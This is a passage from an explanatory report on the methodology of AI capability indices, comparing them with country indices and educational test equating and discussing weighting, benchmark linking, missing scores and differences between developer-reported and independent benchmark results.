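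Francisco Rodríguez, defending the HDI for UNDP, argued that such trade-offs were not relevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs. Ravallion's point is convincing, because any formula that combines several scores sets trade-offs between them, whether or not its builders calculate those trade-offs. However, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that an alternative Ravallion favoured produced less sensible rankings than the HDI, even though its trade-offs were better.

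The Intelligence Index uses an arithmetic mean. Two points gained on its scientific research tasks, weighted at 15%, make up for three points lost on physics, weighted at 10%, whether the model scores 5% or 90% on physics. A geometric mean would favour models without serious weaknesses, but it would also magnify small differences near zero. Suppose model A scores 80% and 1% on two tests, and model B scores 70% and 2%. A has the higher arithmetic mean (40.5 against 36), but B has the higher geometric mean (11.8 against 8.9). If the second test has 100 tasks, B leads only because it solved one more of them than A. Models often score close to zero on new, hard benchmarks, so the arithmetic mean is the safer choice for an AI index.

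### Publishing a range of ranks

Uncertainty analysis measures how much a ranking depends on its builders' choices. Researchers recalculate the index thousands of times with randomly chosen weights, normalization methods or formulas, and publish the range of ranks for each country. When the OECD did this for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, their ranks moved by almost three places on average. The OECD concluded that the index would not be a robust measure if experts disagreed about how to build it as much as the analysis assumed.

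The JRC does a similar analysis for the Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, ran 5,000 simulations, varying the weights, the type of mean (arithmetic or geometric), and whether missing data was estimated or left out. The 90% interval for rank was less than ten places wide for 85 economies. It was more than 20 places wide for seven, including Brunei, which ranked 88th with an interval of 33 places.

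Before 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals that wide. Lagüera González and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stricter rule on missing data, which requires each economy to have at least 66% of the figures in each half of the index.

AI indices follow this practice only in part. Epoch AI's 90% intervals measure how precisely the scores determine each model's capability, assuming the curve and the choice of benchmarks are right. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI to rate AI agents on computer science research and development, and its 90% intervals measure how much the ratings depend on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Ho and colleagues came closer to the JRC's approach by changing the minimum number of benchmarks per model, and they got very similar results.

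Some researchers who use the ECI have checked whether their findings hold with a different index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with its own measure, built from other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.95. It also estimated how fast models lose ground as the frontier advances. For the 93 model versions with values on both measures, the estimate was 2.27 log points a year with its own measure and 2.34 with the ECI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which studies the use of outdated models in academic papers, replaced the ECI with the Intelligence Index. This was possible for only 55% of the papers, but two of the study's main findings kept the same direction.

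Science now counts for 25% of the Intelligence Index. Based on the published, rounded scores, raising that weight to about 35% and cutting the other three categories equally would put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. A publisher could report this threshold beside the ranking, or the share of plausible weightings in which each model comes first.

### The end of Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. Governments used its indicators to plan reforms, a practice the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Oakland Institute, which campaigned against *Doing Business*, argues in *A Landmark Victory* (2021) that the ranking pushed governments to weaken labour and environmental protections. If so, the choice of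 indicators influenced what governments did to climb the ranking.

In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. The World Bank paused the next report, investigated, and ended the series in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders under pressure from national governments pushed researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so. LatestLY's *World Bank to Discontinue Doing Business Report* says that the pressure included efforts to raise China's ranking. Publishing the weights did not prevent this, because people changed the data that went into the formula.

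AI developers also have a reason to care about rankings, and they can use stated weights to see which benchmarks would raise their score most. Ten more points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the Intelligence Index, while ten more on GDP.pdf add 0.5. The ECI's weights are harder to target because they change with the data, but developers can still train for the benchmarks it uses.

Independence from the companies being ranked matters too. Epoch AI's *Overview* says Google DeepMind, whose models the ECI ranks, funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind researchers helped write that paper. Epoch AI describes the ECI as its own independent product and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation. The Intelligence Index is harder to check because many of its tests are private. Artificial Analysis could give an outside auditor access to those tests without making them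 public. The JRC has been invited to audit the Global Innovation Index 15 years in a row.

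## What educational testing requires before two tests share a scale

Country indices mostly apply the same indicators to every country, but examining bodies, like the builders of AI indices, have to compare results from different tests. The problem dates back at least to the First World War, when the US Army used several versions of an intelligence test to prevent cheating. Today, students who take the SAT, a US university admissions exam, on different dates get different questions, but universities treat their scores as equivalent.

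The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares test scores with temperatures. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit for any object because both scales measure temperature. Two tests rarely measure exactly the same thing, so the strength of a link between them depends on how much they have in common.

### Equating, weaker links and prediction

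Equating is the strictest form of linking. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes it as an adjustment for unintended differences in difficulty between versions of one test. After equating, a score from either version can replace a score from the other for any purpose. Weaker links between different tests allow some comparisons, but the scores are not interchangeable.

Prediction has a different goal, which is to make the best guess of a person's score on a test they haven't taken. The simplest formulas for aligning and predicting scores differ only by the correlation r between the tests:

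aligned score = mean of Y + (x − mean of X) × (SD of Y / SD of X)

predicted score = mean of Y + r × (x − mean of X) × (SD of Y / SD of X)

Suppose tests X and Y both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.7. A score of 70 on X aligns with 70 on Y, because both are two standard deviations above the mean. But the best prediction of the Y score for someone who scored 70 on X is only 64, because a score that high probably partly reflects luck or skills that only X tests. Predicting an X score from 64 on Y gives 59.8, not 70.

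Moses lists six conditions for equating:

- **Same construct:** both tests measure the same knowledge or skill.
- **Same testing conditions:** the instructions, time limits, permitted aids and scoring are the same.
- **Equal and high reliability:** both scores contain the same small amount of random error.
- **Indifference:** at any level of ability, it doesn't matter to test-takers which test they get.
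- **Same result in every population:** scores from men and scores from women, for example, produce the same conversion.
- **Symmetry:** converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score.

Equal reliability matters because random error helps some people and hurts others. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a student's true level is 55. The student passes 16% of the time on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and 31% of the time on a test where it is 10 points, so the student is better off taking the less reliable test. A student whose true level is 65 is better off taking the more reliable one.

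No real pair of tests fully meets all six conditions, and critics have called them impractical or even impossible. The conditions are still useful for judging how far a link falls short. For example, one table converted scores between the SAT and its rival, the ACT, although mathematics made up half of the SAT total and only a quarter of the ACT total. Largely for this reason, the right conversion differed for men and women.

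### Who takes which test

The most direct way to link two tests is to give both to one group of people. But people may get tired or benefit from practice, so examiners sometimes have half the group take the tests in reverse order. They can also randomly assign each person to one of the tests. If the groups are large and average 60 on test X and 55 on test Y, Y is about five points harder.

Groups that take an exam in different years may differ in ability, so examiners include the same set of questions, called an anchor, in both years' exams. Suppose last year's group averaged 60 on exam X and 12 out of 20 on the anchor, while this year's group averaged 60 on exam Y and 14 out of 20 on the anchor. This year's group is stronger but scored no higher overall, so Y is the harder exam. To calculate how much harder, examiners have to make assumptions about how each group would have done on the exam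 it didn't take.

The anchor should cover the same material as the full exam. The usual advice is to include at least 20 shared questions, or enough to make up 20% of the test. Errors build up along a chain of exams, as they do in chess ratings. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new version to four old ones, which made a bad link easier to notice and less damaging.

### Three ways to join two scales

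When examiners fit item response theory separately to two exams, each exam gets its own zero point and unit. Mean-sigma linking converts one scale to the other by matching the mean and standard deviation of the common questions' difficulties:

difficulty on scale 1 = A × difficulty on scale 2 + B

A is the standard deviation on scale 1 divided by the standard deviation on scale 2. B is the mean on scale 1 minus A times the mean on scale 2. In this invented example, four questions appear in both exams:

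| Common question | Difficulty on scale 1 | Difficulty on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Q | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| S | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The difficulties are twice as spread out on scale 1, so A is 2. B is 0.5 − 2 × (−0.25), or 1. The same conversion applies to people, so a student at 1.2 on scale 2 is at 3.4 on scale 1.

One bad question can distort the result. Suppose question S leaked before the second exam and many students knew the answer, so its difficulty on scale 2 came out as 0.1 instead of 0.5. A would rise to 2.55 and B to 1.39, which would move the same student from 3.4 to 4.45. With 20 or more common questions, a single leak would usually have a much smaller effect.

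Characteristic-curve linking, which Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord described in 1983, compares expected scores instead of difficulties. The model fitted to each exam gives an expected score on the common questions at each level of ability. The method chooses A and B to bring the two curves of expected scores as close together as possible. This accounts for slopes as well as difficulties, and it reduces the effect of a badly estimated difficulty when almost nobody answers the question correctly.

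Joint calibration avoids a separate linking step by fitting all the answers from both exams at once. Each common question gets one difficulty, and questions a student never saw count as missing data. The ECI is a joint calibration, except that its data are benchmark scores instead of individual answers. But a single fit can hide disagreements. Separate fits would have given question S two difficulties that clearly didn't match the pattern of the others.

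### Tests for different school grades

A mathematics test that suits 13-year-olds is far too hard for most 8-year-olds. To measure progress over several years, examiners use vertical scaling, which puts tests of different difficulty on one scale. Usually, students in neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions, and these shared questions link the tests in a chain from the lowest grade to the highest. Examiners can also give every grade the same extra test, which covers the whole range of difficulty.

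The two designs can produce different estimates of growth. If children learn division in grades 3 and 4, common questions about division will show fast progress in those years and slow progress in grades 5 and 6. A test of the whole subject will show a smaller difference. Moses cites a description of vertical scales as a "ruler that bends".

Methods have also disagreed about whether students' scores grow further apart with age. In the 1980s, many scales based on item response theory showed scores drawing together in higher grades, as if weaker students were catching up, but other methods did not show this pattern. Researchers never settled the cause, but they suspected early estimation methods, tests that measured several skills at once, and scales with unequal steps.

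Unequal steps could have this effect. Suppose a weak and a strong student score 10 and 20 in grade 3, and 30 and 40 in grade 8. The gap is 10 points in both grades, but if we take the natural logarithm of each score, it shrinks from 0.69 to 0.29.

The estimation method also affects the spread of estimates. Some Bayesian methods reduce the spread by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. Maximum likelihood doesn't do this, and its random errors increase the spread. Fitting all grades together also tends to give a smaller spread than fitting them separately. Most vertical scales since the 1980s have not shown the earlier shrinkage, perhaps because estimation methods improved. On an AI scale, similar choices could make the gap between leading and weaker models appear to grow or shrink.

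### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students to track achievement over time. Its 1986 results showed a large fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight rise among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes to the assessment were responsible, but couldn't measure the effect of those changes from the existing data.

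*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts also blamed the test's design and administration for the fall in scores. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. Scores were more spread out than in 1984, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker students most. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the fall was real and partly due to a move away from phonics. The panel's chair, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

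NAEP investigated further during its 1988 assessment. The final report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages and recovered by 1988. But the large fall in the 1986 scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, according to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Repeating old questions had not been enough to make the scores comparable, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its reading trend.

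The report's rule was "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two assessments in a row. When NAEP redesigned its test booklets in 2004, it gave some students the new format and others a version very close to the old one. Comparing the two groups' results from that year could then show the effect of the redesign.

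AI indices can't follow the rule completely because most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years. Reading tests can stay useful for decades, since each new group of 9-year-olds reads about as well as the last. But index builders can keep testing conditions the same for old and new models, and they can wait until two generations of models have been tested on a new benchmark before using it to measure the trend.

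### How strong the ECI's links are

In AI indices, models that have taken both benchmarks serve as the common test-takers. The method works especially well within a single benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided 5,600 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, into 50 sets and fitted each set separately. They then used the 3,467 models that had answered every question to join the sets by mean-sigma linking.

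Models are in some ways better suited than people to linking tests. They don't get tired, and a fixed model doesn't learn from one test before it takes the next. An old model can also take new tests unchanged. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to link 17 sets of results from 2024 to 2026, and assumes that the model's capability did not change.

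The task is harder for the ECI because its benchmarks measure different things. The evidence on how well they agree is mixed. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that estimates of a model's ability agreed closely across most benchmarks used to study pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, but less closely across four benchmarks used to study how models improve when given more computing power to answer.

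In educational testing, a rough threshold comes from a recommendation, cited by Moses, to align two different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, knowing one score cuts the uncertainty about the other by half. The median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks was 0.73, which would cut the uncertainty by only about 32%. Epoch AI's figure is a rank correlation, so the comparison is approximate, but most pairs of benchmarks probably fall below the threshold.

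Reliability and testing conditions vary too. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points on a test with 40 independent questions and 0.4 points on one with 16,000. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark results from outside Epoch AI generally don't come from the same software setup for every model. NAEP's experience shows that differences in testing conditions can look like changes in ability.

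The most serious problem is that the links depend on which models provide them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its estimated capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. GPT-6 Astra's Math-ECI is 6 points above its software score, so a link based only on Astra would make mathematics benchmarks look 6 points easier, relative to software benchmarks, than the full fit does. A link based only on Claude Fable 5.1, which is strong in software, would have the opposite effect.

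Adding more models won't necessarily make a link between benchmarks consistent across groups of models. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* distinguishes a link's accuracy, which improves with more test-takers, from its consistency across groups. Dorans and Holland's *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000) proposed ways to measure inconsistency between groups. Epoch AI could fit links separately for each developer's models and publish the differences.

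The ECI meets the symmetry condition, because all its benchmarks share one scale. But a developer strong in programming would not be indifferent between a programming test and a vision test. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) calls a similar method "score equating", which is too strong a term by the standards of educational testing.

| Type of link | What it requires | Can the ECI claim it? |
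|---|---|---|
| Equating | All six conditions | No |
| Concordance, as between the SAT and ACT | Similar content, difficulty and reliability, and a high correlation | Only for some pairs of benchmarks |
| Vertical scaling | Similar skills and reliability, but different difficulty | Roughly, within one field |
| Prediction | Test-takers with scores on both tests | Yes, for models like those already tested |

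The ECI's structure is closest to a vertical scale. That description fits its links within mathematics reasonably well, since GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath resemble tests for successively higher grades. Even these tests differ in format and reliability, so their scores are not interchangeable.

The evidence supports only prediction between fields. Lin and Lin tested their method by hiding the results of whole groups of related benchmarks and using the rest to predict how models would rank on them. In their larger comparison, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.80 on average. The general ECI can therefore usefully estimate how a typical model will do on a test it hasn't taken, but it will be less reliable for a model with unusual strengths.

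## Missing scores and thin overlap between benchmarks

Models tested on two benchmarks provide the link between them, but most models have been tested on only a few. Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 19%. Other collections are sparser, including Every Eval Ever, a community database. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses that database to study the problem.

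| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | 19% |
| Every Eval Ever | 165 | 36 | 15% |
| Zhu | 782 | 64 | 8% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, before filtering | 188 | 316 | 8% |

The four-axis scale for people and AI models had only 6% of its cells filled.

In Every Eval Ever, 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. If the 15% of cells that are filled were scattered at random, two models would both have a score on a given benchmark 2.25% of the time (0.15²), and would share none of the 36 benchmarks 44% of the time. The real figure is higher because the scores cluster, with different groups of models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

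### Three kinds of missing score

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. A score is missing completely at random if the gap is unrelated to the model or its likely result, as when a server fails during a test. Kearns found incomplete results for 4% of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The gaps had no visible relationship to model size, release date or overall performance, so leaving those models out was reasonable.

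In the second case, known facts explain why scores are missing. Few people run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, and developers skip old tests on which earlier models already score near 100%. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the pattern is systematic. It distorts a plain average, but an estimated scale can account for it if the curve relating capability to score is right.

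In the third kind, missing not at random, whether a score is missing depends on the score itself. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three equally difficult benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, and its developer publishes only the two better results. The average rises from 50% to 55%, which adds 2 points to the model's estimated capability, or more than a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If many developers hide weak results on the same benchmark, that benchmark also looks easier than it is, and models with honestly reported scores on it get too little credit for them.

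### How one error moves many models

In the earlier example, model Y is the only link between X, tested on benchmark A, and Z, tested on benchmark B. If Y scored 94% on A instead of 90%, every model tested only on B would move up by 5.5 points. The order of those models would stay the same, but the progress from X's generation to theirs would look 5.5 points larger.

An error of this size can easily happen by chance. If A has 100 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a miss of at least 4 points happens roughly one time in five. For small errors, the effect on capability is about:

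error in capability = error in score / (slope × score × (1 − score))

With a slope of 0.1, an error of 3 percentage points becomes 3.3 capability points at a score of 90%, but only 1.2 at 50%. The link from A to B uses two of Y's scores, 90% and 10%. If both tests have 100 questions, the link's standard error is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points. A chain of four such links has a standard error of 9.4 points, because the variances of independent errors add.

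Using nine linking models instead of one would cut these errors to a third, or 1.6 points for one link and 3.1 points for the chain. This holds only if the models' errors are independent, so using nine models from one developer may reduce the errors much less.

### New benchmarks on which every model scores low

A new benchmark's slope is hard to estimate from scores near zero, which is why Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark's true difficulty is 150 and its true slope is 0.2. The best model so far has a capability of 140, so it scores 12%. If the slope is wrongly estimated as 0.1, the estimated difficulty has to be 160 to match that score.

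The error can spread to the next model. A new model with a true capability of 155 scores 73%. With the wrong slope and difficulty, that score implies a capability of 170, so the model would be rated 15 points too high if this were its only test. Refitting the scale with the new score corrects the slope, and the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls back to 150. If the estimated slope were too steep, the benchmark would look too easy instead.

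Zhu reduced the effect of missing scores by fitting the scale in two stages. The first used only ten benchmarks, each with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and enough spread in the newer models' scores. The second kept those benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else, so a new benchmark with few scores could not distort the scale. However, any fault in the ten linking benchmarks affects every other estimate.

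### Leaving out models with few scores

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of scores per model. When Ho and colleagues relaxed their minimum of four, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models came out much stronger or weaker than expected. This suggests the threshold matters more for individual models than for the estimates as a whole.

They also left results from before 2023 out of their main analysis, because only a handful of models from those years had scores. Adding about 100 of these older results lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell whether progress was slower then or the links to the older models are poor.

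Stricter rules fill more of the table but make it much smaller, as the options in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* show:

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models left | Benchmarks left | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 188 | 316 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 47.6% |

Even the strictest of these rules leaves more than half the cells empty. It also favours well-known models and popular benchmarks, so it is likely to exclude important but neglected tests.

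Requiring a minimum number of scores for each model doesn't guarantee enough overlap between any two benchmarks. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of search agents, correlate at 0.99 in the same data, but only five models have scores on both. All five are frontier models, and the strongest overall tends to lead on both tests, so almost any two benchmarks would look closely related in such a small group.

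### Averages and rankings with gaps

Averaging the available scores works if few are missing. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive writing by 18 models, is missing 1.15% of its outputs. The gaps are clustered, and one model has no output for six of the 27 workplace chat scenarios. Rescoring on only the scenarios that every model completed did not change the top or bottom of the ranking. Seven models in the middle moved, all within their published ranges. A table that is 80% empty can't be checked this way, because few or no tests have scores for every model.

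Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, handle missing scores by using rankings instead. If model A scores higher than model B on a test that wasn't run on model C, there are three possible complete rankings, with C first, second or last. Their method counts all three equally, which gives C an average place of second. It then adds up each model's average places over all the tests.

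This method correctly orders the three models whose order was reversed by plain averages. It gives an average place of 1.67 to o1-preview, 2 to GPT-4 and 2.33 to Llama 2-70B.

But the method doesn't allow for the strength of the opponents. Suppose an old test ranks model M above two weak models, and a new test ranks two strong models above M. The average places are:

| Model | Old test | New test | Average |
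|---|---|---|---|
| Strong 1 | 3 (not tested) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Strong 2 | 3 (not tested) | 3 | 3 |
| M | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Weak 1 | 3 | 3 (not tested) | 3 |
| Weak 2 | 4.5 | 3 (not tested) | 3.75 |

The ranking method ties Strong 2, M and Weak 1, even though Strong 2 beat M and M beat Weak 1. An estimated scale would use M as a link and put all three in the right order. The ranking method therefore suits occasional gaps in a shared set of tests better than a history in which each generation takes different tests.

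### Predicting the missing scores

Another option is imputation, which estimates the empty cells from the filled ones. *Matrix completion* does this for the whole table at once. The method chosen in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* starts from how well the model usually does and how easy the benchmark usually is, then adds a correction based on the two numbers per model and two per benchmark described earlier.

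To test the prediction method, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. The predictions put two models in the right order 84% of the time, or 92% if their scores were at least five points apart.

GPT-5.5 did better than this, with a median error of 3.5 points, when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks and the scores of five similar models. Without the names, its median error was 4.7 points. Its advantage therefore came from information about those models and tests in its training data, which may have included some of the answers.

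A harder test used only older models' scores to predict those of 27 newer models. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the known scores count as predictions with no error, and some of the models had little more than 20 scores in total. The three models with the most scores, between 65 and 79 each, give a better idea of the accuracy. With ten known scores, the error was 4.2 points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

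A median also does not show how large the worst errors are. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested another method on data from the same project, using a measure that penalises large errors heavily. With results from up to 15 benchmarks for each new model, its error was 0.907 standard deviations, compared with 1.179 for a rival method. Even the lower error is almost as large as the typical spread of scores between models.

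Helm and colleagues used the text of models' answers as well as their scores. Their method treats two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same one. On 16 tasks and ten models from Every Eval Ever, its mean error was 8.1 points when each model had taken about half the tasks and 10.8 when each had taken about a fifth. Matrix completion from scores alone had errors of 10.9 and 14.4. The extra information helped less on a set of HELM tasks with 93 models, where the errors were 10.4 and 10.5.

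Predictions this accurate are good enough for deciding which tests to run next, but not for separating leading models that are a few points apart. An index that treats them as real results will also look more certain than it is. All these studies measured accuracy by hiding published scores, so they can't show how well the methods would predict results that developers chose not to publish.

### What uncertainty intervals leave out

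An estimated scale can leave missing scores blank and report wider intervals for models with little data. The standard errors of Zhu's capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. For a model expected to score 50% on GPQA Diamond, one standard error either way gives a range of about 47% to 53% at the median standard error and about 3% to 97% at the largest.

The ECI's Bayesian intervals also reflect how much data each model has, but they don't account for results that are missing because they were bad. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, used artificial data to measure how much such gaps can affect intervals. When the reasons a result was missing were strongly related to its value, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time in the areas with the most missing results.

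The economist James Heckman's 1979 method can correct for selective reporting by jointly modelling the result and the decision to report it. It raised the figure to 89%, but only when the model included a variable that affected whether a result was reported and not the result itself. Without such a variable, the figure was 40%.

Howe then applied the method to benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from research papers. No such variable was available, and 8 of the 13 fits failed. The other five produced conflicting estimates of whether good results were more likely to be reported. Conference page limits and dataset release dates might serve as the missing variable, but for now there is no reliable statistical correction for unpublished scores.

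### Running more tests

Testing more models on both old and new benchmarks is the only remedy that adds evidence about the links. Scores well away from 0% and 100% are the most useful. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, models can be 55 ECI points apart and still both score between 10% and 90%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, the limit is 21 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 1.6 points a month, WeirdML can link leading models released almost three years apart, while ARC-AGI can link only those released up to about 13 months apart.

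Such a programme need not be expensive. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, five cheap benchmarks predicted the other known scores with a median error of 4.55 points, again counting the five themselves as error-free. Running a small set like this on every new model would guarantee some overlap. But the best models have already saturated GPQA Diamond, one of the five, so the set would need regular replacements. Smaller current models still score in the middle of the range on older tests, so they could link each replacement to the benchmark it replaces.

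## Scores reported by developers and scores measured independently

Indices also depend on who ran the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test on the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. If GPQA Diamond had a slope of 0.1, the two scores, corrected for guessing, would imply capabilities about 5 ECI points apart, which is more than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

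Epoch AI thinks different test settings caused the gap between the reported and independently measured scores. It can't tell which settings, because organisations that publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

### Why one model gets different scores

Even standard benchmark libraries have different default settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI study of four popular ones. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature at 0, while two from OpenAI use 0.5 and 1.0. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

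The software matters more when a model works as an agent, because it determines which tools the model has and when it must stop. Changing only this software moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Developers' own documents contain similar differences. R&D World (2026) collected scores from several of these documents, and Anthropic gives another example in its system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, published at release.

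| What changed | Model | Benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without or with tools | Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% or 64.5% |
| Without or with tools | GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4% or 52.2% |
| One agent or several | Claude Mythos 5 | BrowseComp (web research) | 88.0% or 93.3% |
| Without or with prompts to keep trying | Claude Opus 5 | ExploitBench (hacking) | 9.62 or 10.14 of 16 steps |

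Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam by 17.6 points without tools and 12.3 points with them. On ExploitBench, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that models working at high effort would not run out of time.

Safety measures can lower a score too. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered the safeguards. If both versions did equally well on the other attempts, Fable 5's success rate on the affected ones must have been about 18 percentage points lower than Mythos 5's. The higher score measures what the model can do, but most customers can use only the version with safeguards.

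The rule for counting attempts can matter more than any of these settings. A model that solves each task 30% of the time would average 30% over five attempts, but it would score 83% if one success in five counted as solving the task. Anthropic reported Fable 5's average over five attempts, which avoids this inflation.

Two testers may also use different tasks. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because of technical limits. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 every time, so its score on the full benchmark could be from 87.5% to 100%. Anthropic later replaced Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with the ARC Foundation's scores on a semi-private set.

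Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some successful answers as wrong, so its newer results may not match its earlier ones. In June 2026, it also corrected its description of how it graded BenchCAD, a design benchmark, because the description included a change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests (Anthropic, 2026).

An independent score can be too low if the tester's setup doesn't suit the model. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, 10 points below random guessing, because it often gave answers in the wrong format. Developers know better than outside testers how to get good results from their own models, but they have a reason to choose flattering settings. When comparing models, using the same settings for all of them matters more than finding the best settings for each.

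Developers' comparison tables often mix scores produced under different conditions. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic copied the competitors' scores in its Fable 5 table from the competitors' system cards instead of rerunning the tests. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GPT-5.5's score comes from OpenAI's own agent software, Codex CLI, and the difference in software could easily account for a lead that small.

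### How the indices handle different settings

The ECI combines Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent settings, with results from outside sources, which generally don't. When a model has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. They also exclude agents built for a single benchmark, such as the many built for SWE-bench Verified, because their scores could overstate a model's general capability.

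Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its Intelligence Index itself and lists a model's effort levels separately. This prevents a developer from choosing favourable settings, but a mistake in the firm's setup could affect every test. In the ECI, an error by one outside source usually affects only some of a model's scores.

The four-axis model that includes people treats each of a model's effort levels as a separate test-taker. This avoids having to choose one score to represent the model, and it shows users how much extra effort helps. But it leaves fewer scores for each test-taker, in a table where 94% of the cells are already empty.

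### Why the best score is usually too high

Using a model's best score makes sense if the aim is to measure what it can do at its best. A model that really does better with more thinking time should get credit for it. But the best score is also likely to have benefited from luck.

Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and each run gives either 57% or 63% with equal probability. The better of two runs is 63% three times out of four, so it averages 61.5%, although the model hasn't improved.

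The bias grows with the number of scores to choose from. The next table shows the bias when all settings are equally good and random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column uses a benchmark slope of 0.1.

| Settings tried | Average best score | Error in estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | None |
| 2 | 61.7% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 63.5% | 1.5 points |
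| 10 | 64.6% | 2.0 points |

An error of 1.5 points would be enough to change the order of the leading models. It could also make progress look slightly faster than it is, since many recent models have several effort levels and most older ones had only one.

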